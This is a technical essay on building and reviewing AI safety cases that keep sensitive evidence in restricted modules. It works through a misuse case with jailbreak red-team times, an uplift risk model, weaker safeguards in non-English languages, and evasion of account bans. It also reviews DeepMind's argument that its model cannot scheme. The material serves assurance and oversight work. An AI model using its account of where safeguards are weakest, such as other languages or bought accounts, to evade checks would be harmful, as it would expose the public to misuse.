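A published diagram of the modules shows an arrow from the public layer to the restricted module and another one back, whether or not the argument is circular. Readers have reason to suspect circularity but can't tell from the diagram alone. In an example that McGeorge and Glomsrud use, a system depends on its third component, which depends on the second, which depends on an assumption made for the whole system. The modules form a ring, but the chain of claims ends at an assumption about the outside world.

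To check for a loop, readers need to know which of the module's published goals depend on which of its away goals, but SCSC doesn't require an interface to show this. The developer could add a list of pairs, such as "Early detection relies on Payment for reports", and anyone could do the check by hand. The result would only be as reliable as the list. If the developer publishes a narrower interface that omits dependencies, readers see an arrow in only one direction and have no reason to suspect a loop.

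Someone who can read a restricted module can trace a circular dependency that runs from the public layer through that module and back. If the dependency passes through two restricted modules, only someone who can read both can trace all of it.

### Changes after publication

The public layer can also become outdated after the developer issues it. Suppose it claims that a novice needs more than 100 hours to defeat the safeguards, and cites version 3 of the safeguard tests, in which the fastest attack takes an average of 130 hours. A month later, the testers find a method that takes 80 hours and record it in version 4. The restricted module no longer supports the claim, even though the public text has not changed.

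How far a change spreads depends on what changed. Kelly compares three cases for an aircraft with two applications:

- Engineers rewrite one application but keep all its promises to the rest of the system. Only its own module needs revision.
- They rewrite it so that it interacts differently with the other application. The module on interactions needs revision too.
- They change how the whole system manages memory. Every module may need revision.

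In a larger example, he estimates that a change to one application would leave the other 13 modules untouched if the changed module's interface stays the same. A new version of an AI model is more like the change to memory management, because nearly every safeguard test was run on the old version.

Under strict version control, where every module cites an exact version of every other, revising one module forces new versions of all the documents linked to it. Modules that support each other can then trigger repeated revisions in one another. SCSC suggests a single index that lists which versions belong together and which version of the product they cover.

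If the developer publishes the index, anyone can see that version 4 has replaced version 3, and a commitment would expose an edit made without a new version number. But the public can't tell whether the change matters. A reader of the restricted module can check whether it still supports the public claim, but needs access to the other restricted modules to see whether the change undermines any of them.

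### What a check with full access must cover

Better interfaces would let the public catch many of these faults, but each kind of fault can take a form that only someone who can read every module will find. At least one person or team with full access, preferably independent of the authors, therefore has to check the connections between modules.

Kelly gives three steps for joining modules: match the goals, compare their contexts and evidence, and confirm that every cited element exists. SCSC adds a fourth, which is to judge whether the supporting goals are sufficient. It expects people to carry out the third step against the published interface. That isn't enough for a restricted module, because nobody but its author would then have checked that the interface is accurate. A full check would have to do the following:

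1. Compare every published goal, item of context and dependency with the original inside the restricted module.
2. For each join, confirm that the supporting claim covers the whole context of the claim above it, after allowing for limits deeper in the module.
3. Trace each item of evidence to the test or data it came from, and record where two claims share a source, a team or a scoring method.
4. Follow the support goal by goal through all the modules until it ends in evidence, a stated assumption or an admitted gap.
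5. Confirm that the versions in the index are the ones just checked, and that they describe the system customers are using.
6. Judge whether the supporting claims are enough together, including how the safeguards affect each other.

The last item matters because, as Kelly warns, arguments about the separate parts of a system don't add up to a complete safety case. The parts' combined effects need an argument too. For instance, a rule that bans accounts after several harmful requests and a classifier that detects suspicious patterns within an account may each work well in tests. Together, they may encourage attackers to spread their requests over many accounts, leaving too few in each for the classifier to detect a pattern.

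The checker should publish which versions it examined, which joins it covered and any joins that failed. Most of this can be public even when the reason for a failure must stay restricted.

### Synchronisation points

A check made only at the end will find some faults when they are hard to fix. *Assuring Safety and Security* (Johnson, 2020) proposes a way for safety and security engineers to stay aligned while they work. Each team keeps its own methods and documents, but the two meet at agreed synchronisation points to exchange the information each needs from the other. They begin by agreeing on shared goals and a dictionary of terms, which may give "risk" a different meaning for each team as long as both understand how the meanings are related.

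The teams that write the public layer and the restricted modules could meet when they fix the wording of the shared claims, before the tests begin, before publication, and whenever a restricted module changes. These meetings would be synchronisation points, each with a particular date on which somebody has to look at what the contract says must agree.

Johnson leaves open how many points a project needs and what the teams should exchange at each. Johnson also expects security findings to change faster than safety findings, because security teams face an adversary, so fixed dates alone will miss some changes. If the public layer's authors may not read the restricted module, the meeting also needs someone who may read both. Otherwise, the two teams will only compare interfaces.

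### The costs and benefits of contracts in avionics

Fenn and colleagues describe the benefits and drawbacks of contracts but don't quantify them. The main benefit is that engineers can replace a supporting argument by editing the contract, without changing the module that needs the support. If that module referred directly to a named module, they would have to change it too. The main drawback is the work of showing that contexts are compatible, which the group left for further research.

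They also found that making fewer of a module's goals public makes it easier to work out how far a change will spread, but makes the module harder to reuse. The engineer who assembles the whole case may therefore need to look through a module's private goals, find a useful one and ask the module's owner to make it public. People outside an AI developer can't do this because they don't know which goals to ask for.

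Contracts can also be incomplete. McGeorge and Glomsrud expect a module to be reusable without further work as long as its assumptions stay the same, but their method can't show that the list of assumptions is complete. Experts in the relevant field have to judge that.

### Component safety cases for AI

These dependencies also matter to companies that build products on another company's AI model. A manufacturer that buys a part for a safety-critical system can often get a component safety case with it, which states what the supplier guarantees and under what conditions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of the most advanced AI models do not supply component safety cases.

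They reached this conclusion during a trial with an invented company, RobotCorp, rather than from a survey of developers. RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people, and wants to write their software with a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The team tried to use Google DeepMind's published argument about scheming as a component safety case, and found three obstacles:

- DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google, where the company could count on its own oversight. A customer gets the model without that oversight.
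- The claim concerned severe harm, which the reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp's limit was $10 million, a hundredth of that.
- DeepMind's authors and outside reviewers had identified defeaters that nobody had resolved.

The first two are mismatches between contexts, which RobotCorp could find only because DeepMind had published its scope and assumptions. The team had to design its own controls, and it scaled back its decision from deploying the agent to funding more controls and evidence. Under its draft safety case, even a move from Gemini 2.5 to 2.6 would require a new validation before the agent could merge code again.

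Barrett and colleagues want developers to give customers the conditions under which the safety claim holds, an analysis of how the model can fail or be attacked, and test results for an identified configuration. Parts of the failure analysis would be dangerous to publish, so a developer might show them only to customers who agree to keep them confidential. The conditions under which the claim holds will seldom help an attacker, and without them no customer can tell whether the claim applies to its product.

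## A worked example: a misuse safety case in two layers

Route, Barrier and Upkeep are simplified from the full safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which also covers how the developer would calculate the risk and respond when safeguards fail. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the full case as one possible path. Dividing this safety case into two layers shows how much of a realistic argument can stay public.

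All the numbers in this section are illustrative unless a named source supplies them.

### From testers' hours to a risk estimate

The threshold in the top claim is a fixed amount of added expected harm. The developer starts its estimate of that harm from the red-team tests, scoring every answer a tester obtains on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). Testers keep their accounts during this test, because constant bans would make the results erratic. Whenever the system would have banned a tester, the developer adds the time the separate account-ban team needed to get around a ban.

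This produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests the tester has completed after each hour. The developer converts the curves into risk with an "uplift model", which assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attacker needs. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f(t)* describes how long novices are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the added risk. The tests enter through *p*:

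p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

Here *r* is the number of requests answered, *Q* is the number a novice completes per hour without safeguards, and *E(r)* is the number of hours spent evading the safeguards. A novice reaches the same chance of success as without safeguards, but *E(r)* hours later.

Suppose ten novices a year attempt the harm, and none would succeed without the assistant. With an unsafeguarded assistant, a novice who works for at least 200 hours has a 5% chance of success, and one who stops earlier has no chance. Seven of the ten give up after 210 hours, two after 300 and one after 500.

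| Hours spent evading safeguards | Total hours needed | Novices who persist | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 250 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 300 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 130 | 330 | 1 | 0.05 |

If the threshold is 0.08 additional successes per year, the safeguards have to take a novice more than 100 hours to evade. An average above 100 hours doesn't guarantee that the risk stays below the threshold. If half of the novices needed 20 hours and half needed 240, the average would be 130, but an expected two novices would persist and the risk would be 0.10. The developer therefore has to calculate the risk from the full spread of times, even if it publishes only a bound on the average.

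Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is better than no model. Anthropic decided against a numerical threshold. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that nobody can yet ground such risk estimates in solid real-world statistics, so the company aims to put "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm. That target is easier to defend but harder for an outsider to check, because no particular result would clearly show that the company had missed it.

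### When the safeguards weaken

The developer in the example follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, keeps testing the safeguards after release, and corrects the deployment within one month if it forecasts that the risk will cross the threshold. A correction can mean better safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricted access.

To judge whether a month is quick enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure of all the safeguards. Novices partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the speed of someone with an unsafeguarded assistant. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. The argument depends on the harm being slow to carry out, and wouldn't work if a few days of help were enough.

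Clymer and colleagues cite these policies as evidence that the safeguards will stay in place, along with the judgement that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove the safeguards. This leaves out accidents by the developer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use turned off blocking for contractors' conversations. It also turned off logging, so the company's review mechanisms received no record of the conversations the system flagged. A public claim about upkeep should therefore cover how the developer checks that its safeguards are running.

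### A poor division

The developer could restrict the whole argument and publish two sentences:

> "Expert testers examined the assistant's safeguards against misuse and found them adequate. We are withholding the details for security reasons."

A reader could not answer any of these questions:

- What harm did the developer consider, and how much added risk does it accept?
- Which attackers did it have in mind, and what could they afford?
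- Did the testers examine the version that customers now use?
- How long did they try, and would they have gained anything by succeeding?
- Does "adequate" describe the test results or the overall risk?
- What will the developer do if someone defeats the safeguards next month?
- Has anyone outside the company seen the evidence?
- What finding would show that the statement is wrong?

Anthropic published far more than this, including how many hours its testers needed, but two entries in its report disclose almost as little. Anthropic's policy requires a compelling case that it has mapped the threats. In the matching entry, the company says only that the details of its threat models are internal, though it summarizes them elsewhere in the report. In the entry on models that run on other companies' platforms, it says that findings exist but are confidential, so readers can't tell from that entry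 what it claims about those platforms.

### The public layer

A better division publishes each branch of the argument down to the lowest goal that the developer can safely disclose, and places everything below that goal in a restricted module. In this example, the restricted modules are Safeguard tests A and Test requests B, both from the contract table, and a new module, Risk estimate C, which contains the threat pathways and the inputs to the uplift model.

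The public layer has eight goals of its own:

| Goal | Public wording | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | "The assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk of this harm above the threshold." | Route, Barrier, Upkeep |
| Barrier | "With the safeguards working, help along the known path does not raise the risk above the threshold." | Effort, Coverage, Testers, Likeness, Behaviour, Estimate |
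| Testers | "The testers had at least the skill, resources and motivation of a novice attacker." | Published hiring criteria and pay terms |
| Likeness | "The safeguards in the tests were no harder for a novice to get past than those that customers meet." | Published comparison of the two |
| Behaviour | "The assistant behaves in the tests as it does with customers." | Published analysis |
| Upkeep | "If the safeguards weaken, the developer will restore them or restrict access before the risk reaches the threshold." | Watch, Response, Margin |
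| Watch | "The developer checks that the safeguards are running, and keeps testing them, for as long as the assistant is in use." | Published schedule and results of the running checks |
| Response | "The developer corrects the deployment within one month of forecasting that the risk will cross the threshold." | Published policy and records of practice drills |

Upkeep no longer promises that the safeguards will stay effective throughout, because the response plan assumes that they will sometimes fail.

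The other five are away goals:

| Away goal | Public wording | Module | Context published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | "The assistant can add to the risk only by helping novices along one known path." | C | Experts assessed the assistant without its safeguards |
| Effort | "A novice using the developer's own service would need more than 100 hours, on average, to get the full set of harmful requests answered, even by the fastest method the testers found." | A | A novice can use at most three answers a day |
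| Coverage | "Independent experts found no step missing from the test requests." | B | The experts reviewed the path as they understood it in March |
| Estimate | "At the times recorded in the tests, help along the known path adds less than 0.08 successes per year." | C | Ten novices a year attempt the harm |
| Margin | "If every safeguard failed at once, the risk would take more than one month to reach the threshold." | C | An attempt takes at least 200 hours |

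The developer attaches three further statements to the top goal, so they apply to every goal. The case covers the March version of the assistant that customers use through the developer's own service. A novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The threshold is 0.08 additional successes per year. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* likewise recommends stating the attackers and assumptions alongside each requirement.

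Likeness depends on the limit of three answers a day. The developer normally updates its models only every 24 hours, so a tester who found a general way past the safeguards could get every request answered before the next update. A novice could use only a few answers in that time. Clymer and colleagues therefore also update the safeguards after every three successful requests during the test. This makes the test safeguards adapt faster than the real ones, so the test is fair only if a novice gains nothing from a fourth answer in a day.

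Two other goals need more support than the original case provides. For Coverage, Clymer and colleagues list only "Expert assessment". Feakins and colleagues criticise a different AI safety case for supporting a claim with evidence but no argument. The same objection applies here, so module B should contain the experts' reasons as well as their verdict. For Behaviour, the original evidence includes a judgement from 2025 that models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. A developer would need to establish this again for its current model.

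### One restricted reference in full

The public layer needs a restricted reference for each module. The reference for Safeguard tests A, with invented details, could read as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | Effort, as worded above |
| Scope and assumptions | March version; developer's own service; all published safeguards running; novice with less than $30,000 who can use at most three answers a day |
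| Type and amount of evidence | Red-team test T17, with 20 testers, 40 sessions and 6,000 hours; account-ban test T18, with a separate team of five |
| Role in the argument | Necessary support for Barrier. Estimate also uses the times from T17 and T18. If Effort is false, the top goal has no adequate support. |
| Reason for withholding | M (misuse): the records would help a novice obtain dangerous answers |
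| Who may read it | Twelve named employees have full access. A government evaluator has read a summary but not the logs. Qualified reviewers can apply to the developer's safety office. |
| Version and date | Version 3, 28 March; commitment published on the same date |
| What would overturn it | Novices completing the set in 100 hours or less on average; a new version of the assistant; access through another company's service. Other conditions exist that the developer can't publish. |

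This answers most of the questions that the two-sentence statement left open, and it appears to be complete.

### A hidden limit

Suppose that every prompt in the red-team log is in English. The developer hired testers for their skill, and they all happened to work in English. A context box deep inside module A records this. Clymer and colleagues recommend a varied team of testers and let them submit any input, but no claim in their safety case mentions language, so nothing would remind an author who copied its structure to check which languages were tested.

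Effort is still literally true, because no method *that the testers found* took 100 hours or less. But customers write to the service in many languages, and a reader will assume the claim covers all of them. Suppose a novice writing in another language would need only 40 hours to evade the safeguards. If all the novices used that language, each would need 240 hours in total, and three would persist instead of one. The expected number of successes would then be 0.15 per year, almost twice the threshold, so the top goal would be false even though every entry in the log was accurate.

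Published tests suggest that the gap between languages is real, though its size varies. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report a joint test by government AI institutes of two open-weight models in ten languages. Safeguards in other languages tended to be slightly weaker than in English, and protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

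*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a smaller test of one open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An automated classifier found no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts, but found 35 (9.3%) to 375 prompts in five other languages.

Neither test measured how many hours an attacker would need, and the models were much smaller than a leading commercial assistant, so the results can't replace the missing tests. But they show that a developer can't assume English results carry over to other languages. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief, notes that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English.

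### Moving the limit up

The rule that context travels with a claim exposes the problem if someone with access to module A applies it one goal at a time:

1. The lowest goal is "The fastest method took 130 hours on average". With "in English" added, it remains true and the log supports it.
2. Effort rests on that goal, so it needs the same words. It also remains true.
3. Barrier rests on Effort, but it covers everyone who uses the service. The English tests don't establish it.

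The mismatch resembles the one in the SCSC example, where weekday evidence was used to support a seven-day claim. Effort's context is the developer's whole service, which people use in many languages, so a test in one language isn't enough. The fault was therefore already in the full safety case, and dividing the case made it harder to see.

The limit also affects Estimate, which uses the same test times, and Watch, if the same team continues testing in English after release. It doesn't affect Coverage, which concerns the content of requests rather than their language, or Margin, which already assumes that every safeguard has failed.

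| Goal | New public wording |
|---|---|
| Effort | "A novice writing only in English, and using the developer's own service, would need more than 100 hours, on average, to get the full set of harmful requests answered, even by the fastest method the testers found." |
| Estimate | "If every novice writes only in English, help along the known path adds less than 0.08 successes per year." |
| Watch | "The developer checks that the safeguards are running, and keeps testing them in English, for as long as the assistant is in use." |
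| Other languages (new) | "Writing in another language would not let a novice evade the safeguards any faster." |

The new goal supports Barrier and gets a hollow diamond, because the developer has no evidence for it. The developer also has to make the same changes inside modules A and C, so that the away goals still match their originals, and add "English prompts only" to the reference's scope field. The developer should note in the list of changes that the new version narrows the claim.

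Attackers can learn from the published limit which languages nobody has tested, but this probably helps them only a little, since the general weakness is already public. Some developers publish their coverage anyway. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) lists English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian as the languages of a refusal test, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes using that test again. If later tests find that safeguards are especially weak in one language, the developer should name that language only in the restricted module until it has fixed the problem. It should also withdraw any public claim that the result contradicts.

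If the developer added "when customers use it in English" to the top goal, the argument would be valid again but would no longer support releasing the assistant to everyone, as the developer wants. Restricting the service to English would need a new safeguard with its own tests. The remaining choice is to test more languages, but Vij and colleagues found that literal translations of test requests were insufficient, and that an AI model grading the Japanese responses disagreed with human reviewers 18.9% of the time. Graders often passed responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. A developer relying on such a grader could miss successful attacks and overestimate the time an attacker needs.

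### What the public reader knows now

The reader knows which attackers, version and service the safety case covers, how much added risk the developer accepts, and what the developer promises to do if the safeguards weaken. Five claims rest on evidence the reader can't see, but the reader knows what each claim contributes to the argument. The hollow diamond under "Other languages" shows that the developer hasn't yet established the top goal, whereas the original wording would have led the reader to think it had.

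The reader doesn't know what the path to harm is, which requests the experts wrote, or how the testers got past the safeguards. The public layer also omits how far the average exceeded 100 hours and how widely the times varied, so the reader can't repeat the risk calculation. Nobody, including the developer, knows how long an attack would take in another language. The English limit became known only because someone with access to module A traced it up through the argument, and the public layer would look the same if a second limit were still hidden in that module.

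## What a reviewer without access can check

A reviewer without access could not have found the context box that held the English-only limit. But they could have noticed that customers write in many languages and that the published goals don't cover language, and then asked which languages the testers used. Outsiders can often work out the right question from a public layer even when the answer is in a closed module.

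### The staged review

In its standard for GSN, SCSC sets out a way to review an argument in stages. It lists four steps "at least", then adds a fifth for the evidence:

1. **Understand the argument.** The reviewer identifies the claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence.
2. **Check its form.** The reviewer looks for circles, claims without support, evidence with no clear role and fragments that connect to nothing.
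3. **Check that it says enough.** The reviewer looks for undefined terms and for steps that the author has not explained.
4. **Criticise its substance.** The reviewer asks whether the premises together are strong enough to support the conclusion.
5. **Audit the evidence.** The reviewer confirms that each item exists, supports its claim and comes from competent people using reliable tools.

The first four steps run from easiest to hardest, and each depends on the one before. If an argument fails a step badly, SCSC advises the reviewer to consider stopping, since an argument may look weak in step 4 only because its author didn't explain it well enough to pass step 3.

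In the misuse example, a reviewer can still carry out most of the first three steps when the modules are closed. The away goals contain the exact wording of the restricted claims, so the reviewer can follow the public argument from top to bottom. In step 2, the reviewer can find the hollow diamond under "Other languages". In step 3, the reviewer can look up what "novice" means in the published context.

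A reviewer without access can do only part of step 4. SCSC lists six things to look at, which the table below shows separately. The reviewer can do step 5 only for public evidence. In the table, "interface" means the fuller kind that a developer might give a government evaluator. Each column adds to the one on its left.

| Check | Public layer only | Interface as well | Full contents of the module |
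|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the argument | The public argument and the restricted claims it uses | Everything the module offers and needs | The argument inside |
| Check its form | Gaps and circles in the public part | Gaps that the module's author declares, and possible circles through the module | Undeclared gaps, and the exact path of any circle through this module |
| Check that it says enough | Undefined terms and unexplained steps in public | Missing definitions in the listed goals | Limits that the author left out of the interface |
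| Coverage: does the support cover the whole claim? | Whether the restricted claims would cover the claims above them | Whether the listed limits leave a gap | Whether the evidence covers the restricted claims |
| Dependency: are separate lines of support independent? | Only overlaps that the developer discloses | Tests or modules that appear in two places | Shared data, testers and methods within the module |
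| Definition: is a claim too narrow or too broad to be useful? | Public claims | All listed claims | All claims |
| Directness: does the evidence bear on the claim itself? | The stated type of evidence | Titles of the evidence | The evidence |
| Relevance: does the evidence concern the right system? | The stated version and service | The context of each listed goal | The settings that the testers actually used |
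| Robustness: how easily could a small change overturn the result? | Seldom possible | Seldom possible | The margin and the spread of results |
| Audit the evidence | Public evidence | Public evidence | All evidence in the module |
| Look for contrary evidence | Whatever outsiders can find or test for themselves | The same, with better ideas of where to look | Unwelcome results, if the author kept them in the module |

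Without seeing a restricted module's contents, a reviewer can judge how its claims fit into the argument but has little basis for judging whether they are true. The interface helps much more with the first judgement than the second, and only if its author filled it in accurately.

### The conditional verdict

Suppose a reviewer works through the public layer and finds no fault. The verdict should then take this form: *if the restricted claims hold in their published context, the top claim follows.*

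"Follows" is a little strong. SCSC notes that safety arguments are generally inductive, so even true premises make the conclusion probable rather than certain. The reviewer means that the restricted and public claims together would be good enough grounds for the top claim.

The closest established idea is in SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), a companion to the standard. An argument whose claims still lack evidence may be "valid but unsupported", and the case as a whole is then not yet sound. SCSC is describing unfinished cases, whose evidence may not exist yet. A closed module may hold plenty of evidence, but a reviewer who can't see it is in much the same position as one reviewing an unfinished case.

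Endorsing the top claim means accepting the premises, whereas the conditional, that the top claim holds if the restricted claims do, can be correct even if every restricted claim is false. The conditional can also be trivial. Suppose a developer publishes the top goal with only one away goal beneath it, "The safeguards keep the risk of this harm below the threshold". The top goal follows, but the reviewer has learned nothing, because the restricted claim already contains the conclusion. The more a developer puts into its restricted claims, the more easily it gets a favourable conditional verdict. Reviewers should therefore state how much of the argument they could examine, and refuse to give a verdict if they could examine almost none of it.

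An unfavourable verdict needs no such condition. If the top claim wouldn't follow even if every restricted claim were true, the argument fails whatever the modules contain. Suppose the developer had left out Estimate and rested the risk claim on Effort alone. A reviewer could object, without seeing the logs, that an average can hide many fast attacks. The objection would show that the developer hasn't shown the assistant to be safe, not that the assistant is dangerous.

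For the corrected version of the worked example, a reviewer might write:

> "The top goal follows if Route, Effort, Coverage, Estimate and Margin are true in the contexts published with them, and if someone also establishes Other languages, for which the developer offers no support. We had no access to modules A, B and C and have not judged whether their claims are true. We checked the published support for the other goals and found it adequate."

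The reviewer states the conditions first, which makes it harder to quote the conclusion without them. The reviewer also separates the claims whose support is withheld from the one that has no support. A real statement should also give the date and the edition of the public layer. It should not include words such as "approved" or "validated", or the phrase "we found no problems", which readers will take to cover the restricted modules.

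### What six outsiders found in DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives some idea of what outsiders can find in practice. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months and had little contact with Google DeepMind. The company clarified its top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

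Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts. Some members of the team then checked the logic, while others modelled the system, weighed the evidence or wrote "counter-cases", which are arguments that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion.

DeepMind argues that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then argues from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

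The reviewers' first complaint was about scope. In DeepMind's diagram, the top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text mostly concerns harm through scheming, and the abstract says only "almost certainly incapable". The case covers internal deployment, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether the claim covered the language model alone or also the tools, memory and monitors around it. Nor could they tell whether anyone had used the case to make a deployment decision.

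Several central terms had no precise definition, including "top human-level stealth", "basic situational awareness" and "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind had described severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

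Barrett and colleagues also found premises with too little support. One is that humans under default oversight can't cause severe harm. The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for this, but in the paper they found only a short analogy with the oversight of employees. They gave two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty software.

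The counterexamples are good but not decisive. Knight's loss is less than half the reviewers' own threshold. Both events were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate sabotage. It would then have to narrow the premise and find evidence for the narrower version.

All of these objections rest on DeepMind's published wording and on public facts, so a reviewer could have raised them even if the test results had been secret. For another important finding, the reviewers needed to see the tests. DeepMind used eleven tests of situational awareness, and in nine of them the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers concluded that there were only about three distinct tests. If DeepMind had put the descriptions in a restricted module and published only the number of tests, outsiders would have credited it with eleven distinct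 tests.

DeepMind had made the tests public, and the reviewers praised it for that. The project is therefore better evidence about outside review than about review of a closed module, where outsiders would probably find less.

The missing safety documents limited the review in other ways. Without risk targets or a classification of how critical the system was, the reviewers couldn't say what quality of evidence would have been enough. DeepMind had listed doubts about its own argument but hadn't estimated the remaining risk or explained why it was acceptable, so the reviewers couldn't assess that risk or how much confidence the top claim deserved. They built their own model of the system, with eleven components, but they couldn't learn from it what DeepMind had assumed.

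About half of the 20 or so defeaters in the reviewers' list had already appeared in DeepMind's paper, so what outsiders find depends partly on how candid the developer is. Many of the team's main concerns also emerged when members first read the case individually, especially from those with experience of safety assurance, which suggests that a much shorter review could find a good deal. The team says that with closer contact it might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material, much as SCSC recommends when a step fails. But this was a single review by people who set out to find fault, and the case may have been only a research exercise.

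### Raising a defeater against a closed module

A reviewer may have a specific doubt about a claim whose support is restricted. Suppose module A supports Effort with tests in which the testers replaced banned accounts by opening new ones. An outsider who doesn't know this might still ask what happens if a novice buys accounts from other people.

A reviewer can record such doubts using GSN's dialectic extension. The reviewer writes a goal that contradicts or casts doubt on part of the argument, or a solution that refers to contrary evidence, and draws a dashed arrow from it to the target. The target can be any element or link, including an away goal. A cross marks an element that a challenge has defeated. Others can dispute the reviewer's challenge in the same way, and if they succeed, the cross moves from the original claim to that challenge.

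SCSC stresses that a challenge must have the right target. If a test log is accurate but doesn't support the claim above it, the reviewer should challenge the link between them rather than the log. Outsiders can't be this precise about a closed module. They can challenge Effort, its published context or the step from Effort to Barrier, but someone with access has to find out which part of module A the doubt affects.

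In the worked example in SCSC's standard, a challenge defeats its target as soon as somebody draws it, and the target recovers if the challenge fails. That would suit a small team but not a public document, since anyone could cross out any claim. SCSC also allows a process in which the doubt stays open until someone resolves it. The developer could then record the result without publishing the details:

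| What the person with access finds | What the developer publishes | What outsiders can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The tests covered bought accounts, and Effort holds | An away goal, "The times behind Effort allow for bought accounts", challenges the objection, which gets a cross | Someone has answered the doubt, but the evidence for the answer is hidden too |
| The tests left out bought accounts, and nothing else covers them | Effort gets a cross until the developer narrows it or runs the missing tests | Barrier has lost necessary support |
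| Nobody has looked yet | The objection stays, with no cross on either side | Effort is in doubt |

Using away goals as restricted answers extends the standard, although its rules appear to permit it. The first row is only as trustworthy as whoever did the checking, so the entry should name that person or body and give the date. In its guidance, SCSC suggests keeping a separate "side-argument" that shows who reviewed the case, when, and how the authors resolved each comment, including which ones they rejected and why. The developer could keep the full side-argument in the restricted module and publish a version without the sensitive reasons. Outsiders can also publish their own list of challenges, using the identifiers in the public layer, so the developer can't hide an awkward question by leaving it out.

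The public record may help attackers. If Effort is marked with a cross a week after someone asks about bought accounts, attackers will infer that buying accounts works. Answering harmless objections at once and delaying answers to serious ones also reveals which objections are serious, though more slowly. The developer could instead publish every answer after the same fixed period, perhaps 30 days, and use that time to repair any real flaw. During this period the public may be relying on a claim that the developer knows to be false, so the developer should tell an evaluator with access about the flaw immediately, and the evaluator should be able to insist on restricting the service.

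### The objection that structural review lends unearned credibility

A critic could accept all of this and still think that reviews without access do more harm than good. Few people will read the verdict closely. Most will hear that independent experts examined the safety case and conclude that the experts found the system safe. The developer gets the benefit of a review while withholding the evidence most likely to embarrass it. A well-written safety case could also pass every structural check even if the test log behind it were false.

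Safety engineers have long had similar worries about safety cases in general. SCSC warns in its guidance that a case can give the "deceptive" appearance of a good argument. It quotes Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft, as saying that safety cases tend to give the answer the customer or designer wants. It also quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who thinks certifiers should try to show that a system is *unsafe*. A tidy public layer might make the problem worse, because readers may mistake a clear argument for a well-supported one.

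The best reply to the concern that a review lends the developer credibility is that the public layer will impress some readers even without one. If nobody reviews it, an undefined term or a conclusion that doesn't follow may go unmentioned. The DeepMind review team followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. The team admired the clarity of the argument but reported important gaps. A reviewer who is free to publish such findings does more than lend the developer credibility.

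The reply depends on that freedom. If the developer chooses the reviewers, pays them and decides which reports to release, the public will mostly see favourable verdicts, and the critic will be right. Reviewers should therefore secure the right, before they start, to publish their full verdict whatever it is, and to correct the developer if it quotes the conclusion without the conditions. Even then, some readers will probably forget the conditions. Neither SCSC nor Barrett and colleagues tested how the public understands such verdicts, so a conditional verdict shouldn't be the only outside check on a decision to release a dangerous system, and someone independent still has to read the modules.

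## How much confidence an unseen module can support

Reviewers who give a conditional verdict leave open how likely the restricted claims are to be true. Anyone deciding whether to buy the system or oppose its release needs some view on that too. Probabilities can help even when one is unknown, because the structure of the argument limits how much difference the unknown probability can make.

Confidence here means the probability that a particular reader gives to a claim. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) treats it as a subjective judgement, preferably reached by consensus, rather than a measured frequency. Under its method, assessors can include a separate part of a safety case by copying its argument into the main one, or by evaluating it separately and representing it with a single figure, the confidence in its top claim. Outsiders can't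 copy an argument they haven't read, so for a restricted module they depend on the figure.

### When every claim is necessary

Suppose a top claim needs *n* lower claims, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and would follow if all of them were true. The probability that they are all true lies between

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) and min(p₁, …, pₙ)

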